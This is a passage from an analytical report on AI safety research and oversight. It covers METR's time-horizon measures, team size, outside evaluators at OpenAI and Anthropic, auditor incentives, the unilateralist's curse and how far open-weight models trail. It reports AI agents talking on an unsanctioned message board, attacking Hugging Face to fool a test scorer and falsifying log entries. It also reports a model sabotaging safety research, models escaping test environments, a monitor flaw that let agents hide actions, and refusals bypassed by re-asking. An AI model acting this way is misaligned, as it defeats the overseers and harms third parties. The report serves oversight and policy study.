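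The main difficulty has been keeping up with the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the test with 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already described the new version as nearly saturated. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. METR also has to skip some models because of limited capacity, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

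Longer tasks will make this problem worse. If three people each attempted one task that took a month of working time, they would need about 500 hours between them, a fifth of the human time in the original study. Dozens of such tasks would cost millions of dollars and take months to prepare, and by then the models might have improved again. A small group may need much more money to keep the measure useful than it needed to invent it.

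METR also publishes its data, so others can check its conclusions. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduced METR's chart and fitted different statistical models to the same results. It found that how long a task takes a person is a good overall guide to how difficult it is for AI, but that the pattern bends noticeably for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's internal tests this way.

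### Team size across science

These examples fit a pattern found in science more generally. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often introduce new ideas, while large teams more often develop existing ones.

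Their measure of disruption is based on what later papers cite. If a paper opened a new direction, later researchers should cite it without also citing the older work it was based on. If it mainly extended the older work, they should cite both. The formula is:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. D ranges from −1 to 1.

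Wu, Wang and Evans found that research became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Differences in subject explained only a small part of the decline. The same scientists did less disruptive work when they joined larger teams. But small teams' work took longer to attract attention, and often attracted none.

Critics say the measure partly reflects how many references a paper has. A paper with 80 references gives later researchers more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 20 does, so it scores lower even if it is just as original. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli took this into account and found that the effect of team size was very small. Among papers with eight or more authors, larger teams were slightly more disruptive.

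Another problem with applying the result to AI safety is that a small team isn't the same as a small organisation. Eight people wrote the original paper on emergent misalignment, and nine wrote OpenAI's follow-up. METR is a small organisation, but its time-horizon paper had 26 authors. By the standard of Wu, Wang and Evans, METR's team was large and OpenAI's was fairly small. OpenAI's advantage over Betley and colleagues was access to GPT-4o's internal workings, a factor the study of team size doesn't cover.

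The finding is therefore only weak evidence for small organisations, and better evidence that a large developer should let some researchers work in small groups with their own plans.

### Whether automation changes the balance

Until recently, a team that wanted to run more experiments had to hire more people. AI agents can now do some of the work. For example, a person spending two minutes on each of the 55,794 papers in the survey of conference papers would need about 1,860 hours to classify them all, or roughly a year of full-time work. A language model classified them for a project that ran on a small grant.

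The gain from AI tools is harder to measure for more difficult work. METR found in 2025 that these tools slowed down experienced software developers. Its newer data suggests that later models speed them up, but METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study rather than work without AI. The true gain is therefore probably larger than the data shows.

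Open-ended research is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. These cases suggest that agents learned to carry out experiments before they learned to judge which results were worth having, though two cases are limited evidence and newer models may already do better.

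If that remains true, small teams should benefit. Good judgement doesn't require a large budget, and a researcher with an unusual idea could test it without first persuading a funder to pay for three engineers. Emergent misalignment was discovered because Betley asked a model questions that weren't part of the plan. Cheaper labour would let more people follow up that kind of hunch.

How much small teams benefit from automation depends on how much computing power their research needs. Suppose a study of an open-weight model costs $100,000 in researchers' time and $20,000 in computing. If AI agents cut labour costs by 90%, the total would fall from $120,000 to $30,000, and the same budget would pay for four times as many studies. If a study of how alignment methods work on very large models costs the same in labour but $2 million in computing, the total would fall only from $2.1 million to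 $2.01 million, and the same budget would pay for less than 5% more studies. These figures are illustrative, but they show why automation would help most with the kind of research that small teams already do.

Agents also need computing power, which favours large developers. Most people who work on AI safety are outside those companies, so labour is the one resource that has been relatively plentiful for small actors. If agents replace much of that labour, a developer with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many research agents. It would also have its newest models first. It might not use these agents for safety research, however, because they could be making its next model more capable instead.

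Over the next few years, small teams will most likely do more research than they do now but a smaller share of the total. This is good for safety if the additional research is useful, whoever does it. It is less good for the variety of research, because a few companies would decide which questions most of the AI agents worked on. Grants of computing power may then matter more to small teams than grants for salaries.

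Small teams would also have to trust agents they didn't build. When Anthropic let the model that had learned to cheat help with real safety research, the model tried to sabotage the work. Anthropic knew the model was misaligned and was watching for sabotage. A team of three that rents agents from a developer to look for faults in that developer's models would be much less likely to notice it.

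## Whether outsiders can check large laboratories

Outside evaluators depend heavily on the companies they check. In August 2026, three researchers who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents reported that they relied on an OpenAI model to go through most of the evidence. They worked at OpenAI's offices, on data the company gave them, and could answer only the questions it had agreed to.

### What an evaluator needs

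A third-party evaluator needs access to the model to find faults in it. For many questions it also needs the developer's records, such as training data or logs of what the model did inside the company, and enough time to study them. It must be free to publish what it finds. Employees who talk to evaluators, and evaluators who publish bad news, need to know that the company won't dismiss or sue them. Someone must also have a duty to respond to the findings.

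Outside checks on a large laboratory can fail if any one of five things is inadequate: access, time, freedom to publish, legal protection or the laboratory's duty to respond. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80% chance of being good enough, the chance that all five were would be 33%. Perfect access would raise it only to 41%.

### Testing from outside and before release

Anyone with an account can test a released model. The company doesn't choose these testers or approve what they publish, so this is the most independent kind of checking. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment through a service OpenAI sold to the public. But the testers see only the finished product, so any fault they find has already reached customers. Filters may also block an answer the model would otherwise have given, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of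 service.

Testing before release can catch faults earlier. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of deception and hacking ability, among other risks. Early access can also help testers after a release. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked, then found two security flaws in the released product. A shorter test might have wrongly dismissed these flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought nobody could exploit them, and discovered only on further analysis that an attacker could.

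Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings that testers tried. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Neither testing by customers nor testing just before release covers models that stay inside the company. For example, about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

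### Working inside a company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with some of the access its staff have. OpenAI tried this between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

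Two outsiders, METR and Redwood, found serious faults within three weeks, which is good evidence that this kind of access is useful. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI removed from it. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

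### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and many of their tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

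OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI invited the team for two days, then asked it back twice, for six days in total. It gave the team about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

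The extra visits gave the team much better evidence. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. It later received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

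OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), already said that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and compromised systems at both companies. OpenAI had also disclosed the message board at a conference on 5 August. The investigators added a detailed explanation of the agents' motives. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and cared less about stealing the answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. The outside report quotes this reasoning at length, whereas OpenAI's 37-page technical report quotes almost none of it.

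Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts with entries that agents had falsified. These were small and obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. The falsified entries still matter to auditors, who rely on such logs to find out what a model did. The team couldn't rule out having missed subtler falsification.

### What the investigators could not settle

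The investigators had six days, which was far too little time to read the evidence. If the transcripts averaged 750,000 words, probably an underestimate, one person reading 120,000 words every working day would need more than 30 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using another company's model, if the developer allowed it to see the data.

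The terms also excluded some of the most important questions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an independent inquiry should ask whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to ask either question, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

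OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether they thought it had removed anything important. They identified only one such passage, about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The arrangement gave readers a fair idea of what was missing. It would have been much less useful if OpenAI could also have hidden that it had removed something.

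### What changed afterwards

It is hard to tell how much the investigation changed OpenAI's behaviour, because the company was also responding to the attack itself and had already paused some training before the report came out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. But OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings, and nobody asked the investigators to check whether it did.

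The clearest change was in the companies' promises. On 12 September Amodei said Anthropic would give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The investigation had shown that outsiders could study a sensitive incident at a frontier developer and publish a useful account within weeks, which probably made these promises more credible.

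OpenAI's relations with evaluators then became more strained. In October it fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired are likely to say less, and evaluators often learn from employees where to look.

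### When the tests go wrong

Outside testing can itself cause accidents. Meta and Google have reported misconfigured tests involving Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also acknowledged incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, but said these were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

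A realistic hacking test has to give the model something to attack. Testers normally build an imitation network and cut it off from the internet. If they leave a connection open by mistake, the model may follow its instructions and break into a real company's network, even if it has no hidden aims.

Every organisation that runs such tests adds another place where this can happen. Using a contractor also divides responsibility, since the developer and the contractor may each assume the other has checked the connections. A contractor that serves several developers could repeat one mistake with all of them. Keeping tests in-house wouldn't solve the problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test that OpenAI ran itself. It would be safer to name one person who must confirm that the environment is sealed, and another who watches the test and can stop it.

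These accidents also qualify the case for giving many small groups access to the most capable models. A group that only asks a model questions can do little damage if it sets up its test badly, but one that tests hacking agents needs security nearly as good as the developer's, which few small organisations can afford.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. In October it also gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal access roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without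 permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can request redactions only for certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

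The terms of access matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before this programme, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, but kept the right to remove anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

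METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that redacting evidence made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the evidence was, he said, commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen.

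METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the company's August report more favourably and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It is unclear whether this influenced the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced at the end of November.

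### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, on agreed claims and selected models |
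| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.)

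The four assessors have much less access than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. None of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. All four assessors could still produce useful work, and no law required OpenAI to invite them.

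Apollo's agreement shows how detailed such terms can become. A team of six will write two public reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists security risks, intellectual property and technical difficulty as grounds on which OpenAI can withhold information. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

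These rules would make it hard for Apollo to use a tip from a worried employee. The employee would have to accept that OpenAI knew about the conversation, and OpenAI could then refuse to confirm what the employee had said. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had refused, which is a protection, but readers wouldn't learn what the problem was.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Apollo has already used this right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. An inconclusive report would still be better than a reassuring one based on the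 same evidence.

### The White House Accord and state laws

In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its November agreements help meet this commitment. The accord's wording lets a company choose a friendly auditor and a narrow question. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had published much more about their arrangements than the other signatories had.

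State law could require audits that laboratories now allow voluntarily. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to seek certification, but the certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits of AI developers.

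A legal duty would help most with access and response, because a company couldn't end it when the findings become embarrassing, as it can with a voluntary arrangement. Legislators would still have to specify what an audit covers. Otherwise a company could comply with a few days' work on a harmless question. If Gan's model is right, audits alone also wouldn't slow the race.

### Who pays the auditors

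Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The standard cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts.

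METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. For the Hugging Face investigation this was worth about $400,000, more than many small organisations could have spent on six days' work. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire may be entirely honest, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it.

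Access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. METR depends on frontier developers for access, and an organisation that publishes harsh criticism may not be invited back. The evidence from Anthropic so far is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR publicly rejected the argument in the company's risk report. But one case doesn't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a major release.

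People also move between laboratories and evaluators. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI, then left in 2022 to found METR. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations, and that she would be more effective at arguing for safety from outside. Former employees know where faults are likely to be, so banning them from auditing would make audits worse. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may avoid offending it. Developers also worry that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. A waiting period before evaluators could work for any frontier developer would reduce both problems, but would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

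A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, receive a fixed fee from a central fund and have their work checked afterwards. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could choose their auditors. The approach would be harder to apply to AI because competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas an inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring again.

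### Whether auditing will consolidate

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and there are few of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Placing six people at each of the five frontier developers would have used all of METR's roughly thirty staff in 2025.

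Even six evaluators may be too few for one developer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice.

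If laws require audits, large firms will probably do many of them. Developers prefer to trust a few organisations with their secrets, and an auditor with many clients can spread the cost of secure offices and specialist staff. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which no evaluation nonprofit could match. Financial auditing has become similarly concentrated, with four firms auditing most of the world's large listed companies. Regulators have worried about losing another firm since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

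Larger auditors could afford to lose a client and could compare safety practices across several developers. But if they all used the same tests, they would all miss the same faults. Small evaluators are more likely to try something different, and they can still do narrow assessments that don't require a large staff, as Transluce is doing at OpenAI. Regulators could protect some of that variety by letting several organisations share an audit, with a large firm checking records and procedures and smaller ones testing the models. They could also make developers change auditors every few years, provided that enough competent ones remain.

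## Whether wide access to powerful models is a hazard

Small evaluators and research groups can do more when they have powerful models to study. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, including people who want to cause harm and people who might cause it by accident. As more organisations become able to publish such a model, it becomes more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger.

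### One optimist is enough

Suppose five organisations each hold a model that would do more harm than good if anyone published its weights. All five want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. With ten organisations it would be 89%.

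This is the unilateralist's curse, which also arises when any one of several donors can fund a dangerous project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model an action whose true value to the world is V. Each actor estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

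P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the errors in actors' estimates of an action's true value, V, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the action beneficial, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead is 58%. If V is −2, each actor's chance of making that mistake falls to 2.3%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 11% with five actors and 90% with a hundred. A very harmful release therefore goes from unlikely to likely as the number of organisations able to make it grows from a few to many.

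Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, whatever the average opinion is. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but the rabbits arrived in 1859 because one landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm.

The same formula applies when one actor can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a worthwhile pause in AI development requires five developers to agree, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 67% of the time. Having more independent developers can therefore lead to too many rash releases and also make joint restraint too rare.

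Actors can reduce the unilateralist's curse by sharing what they know before they decide. They can also demand stronger evidence before going ahead, because the inaction of others suggests that an optimist has overestimated the benefits. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 if one other actor could also go ahead, and at least 1 if three others could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all actors, however carefully they reason. The objection is fair, but a company that profits from a release has little reason to demand stronger evidence. If the five actors tended to make the same mistakes, the chance of a release would also be nearer 20% than 67%.

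Another reply is that unilateral action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This reply is weaker when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies.

### AGI in a vulnerable world

Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a more extreme scenario in which a very large number of people could build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Restraint by the leading companies would then achieve little, because somebody else would probably build dangerous AGI anyway.

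Her argument holds only if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI and small teams can reproduce the leaders' results for far less money. The leaders' methods must also leak, perhaps through theft or because researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and individuals must have access to much more computing power. In a related scenario, someone builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe systems that follow.

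Unsafe AGI is probably easier to build than safe AGI, which has to meet an extra requirement, but nobody knows how much easier. Frontier developers now publish much less about their methods than they used to, which makes them harder to copy. The other conditions that would make wide access a hazard depend on how quickly capabilities spread. Researchers can partly measure this by how soon open-weight models match closed ones and how large a model people can train without a data centre.

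### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

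The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a longer attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

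Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put the lag on offensive hacking at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave its October estimate of six to seven months on hacking for the newer GLM-5.3.

The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and suggests that the lag is almost twice what public ones show. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another leading Chinese model was significantly behind the newest frontier models at hacking. But results vary with the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)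 reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws.

These models come from substantial companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rather than from small actors, and the largest open models need expensive machines to run. But the hardware barrier doesn't last long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched a given level of frontier performance within a year.

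The open models were also cheap to use and did little to prevent misuse. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Developers can train a model to refuse more firmly, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

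### Training without a data centre

Slow connections limit people who want to train a model together without a data centre. Chips in a data centre exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

Developers have found several ways to deal with this problem. Each participant can train a copy of the model for many steps before sharing any changes, then compress and send only the largest ones. Participants can also each hold one part of the model and pass intermediate results to one another. These methods slightly reduce the quality of the trained model, and the reduction grows with the number of participants.

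*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the first approach to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave during training. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. An automatic validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model, so strangers didn't have to trust one another. The finished model scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests.

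Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. He also reports that the decentralised training involved about 20 participants, each with eight B200s. These are expensive data-centre chips, so the participants were not hobbyists. 0G Labs (2026) disputes the project's claim to be the largest of its kind, saying in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in 2025.

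A July 2026 project relied more on ordinary graphics cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer cards. The model was split into seven parts, and each machine held only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the network was still 63% as efficient as a data centre. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, ran the software that admitted new machines, so it could have turned participants away.

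Decentralised training runs are tiny by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 needed 5 × 10²⁶, about a thousand times as many. The computation used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

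Small actors may not need to catch up with the largest developers to matter. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is more than three times what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. A volunteer network of that size could therefore train a strong model if its organisers had data and methods as good as Moonshot's, which would be difficult to achieve.

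Large companies may also spread training over several sites, mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build very large single sites first. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also says that dividing the load makes power easier to find. A regulator would still deal with one company, so this kind of decentralisation is much less of a problem than an open network.

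### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about six months, a safeguard that only the leading companies use keeps a capability from the public for about six months. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to write a certain kind of attack, and its developer blocks requests for it. By July, someone could download an open model with similar capabilities and remove its refusals. The protection lasts longer only if the companies behind the open models also adopt safeguards that downloaders can't easily remove.

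Those companies have shown some signs of caution. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was initially giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model at hacking, so the restriction can't have lasted much more than two months. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. This works better for biology than for hacking, because much of what a model must learn to repair software also helps it break software.

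The length of the lag also depends on how followers catch up. Some train their models on a leading model's answers, a shortcut called distillation, which they can't do until they have access to the leading model. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, delays these followers but not companies that make the same discoveries on their own.

In *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard*, Matuschak (2023) doubts that a few organisations could keep exclusive control for long. Better algorithms steadily make training cheaper, thieves regularly break into valuable computer systems, and former employees take their knowledge with them. If he is right, the months of lag are most useful as time to prepare. AISI also sees the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have anything as good, which is close to defensive acceleration but with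 a deadline.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

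The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before every user has received the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what it repairs. In an experiment reported by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can respond well in this case by delivering updates faster, because copying a finished update to millions of computers costs almost nothing.

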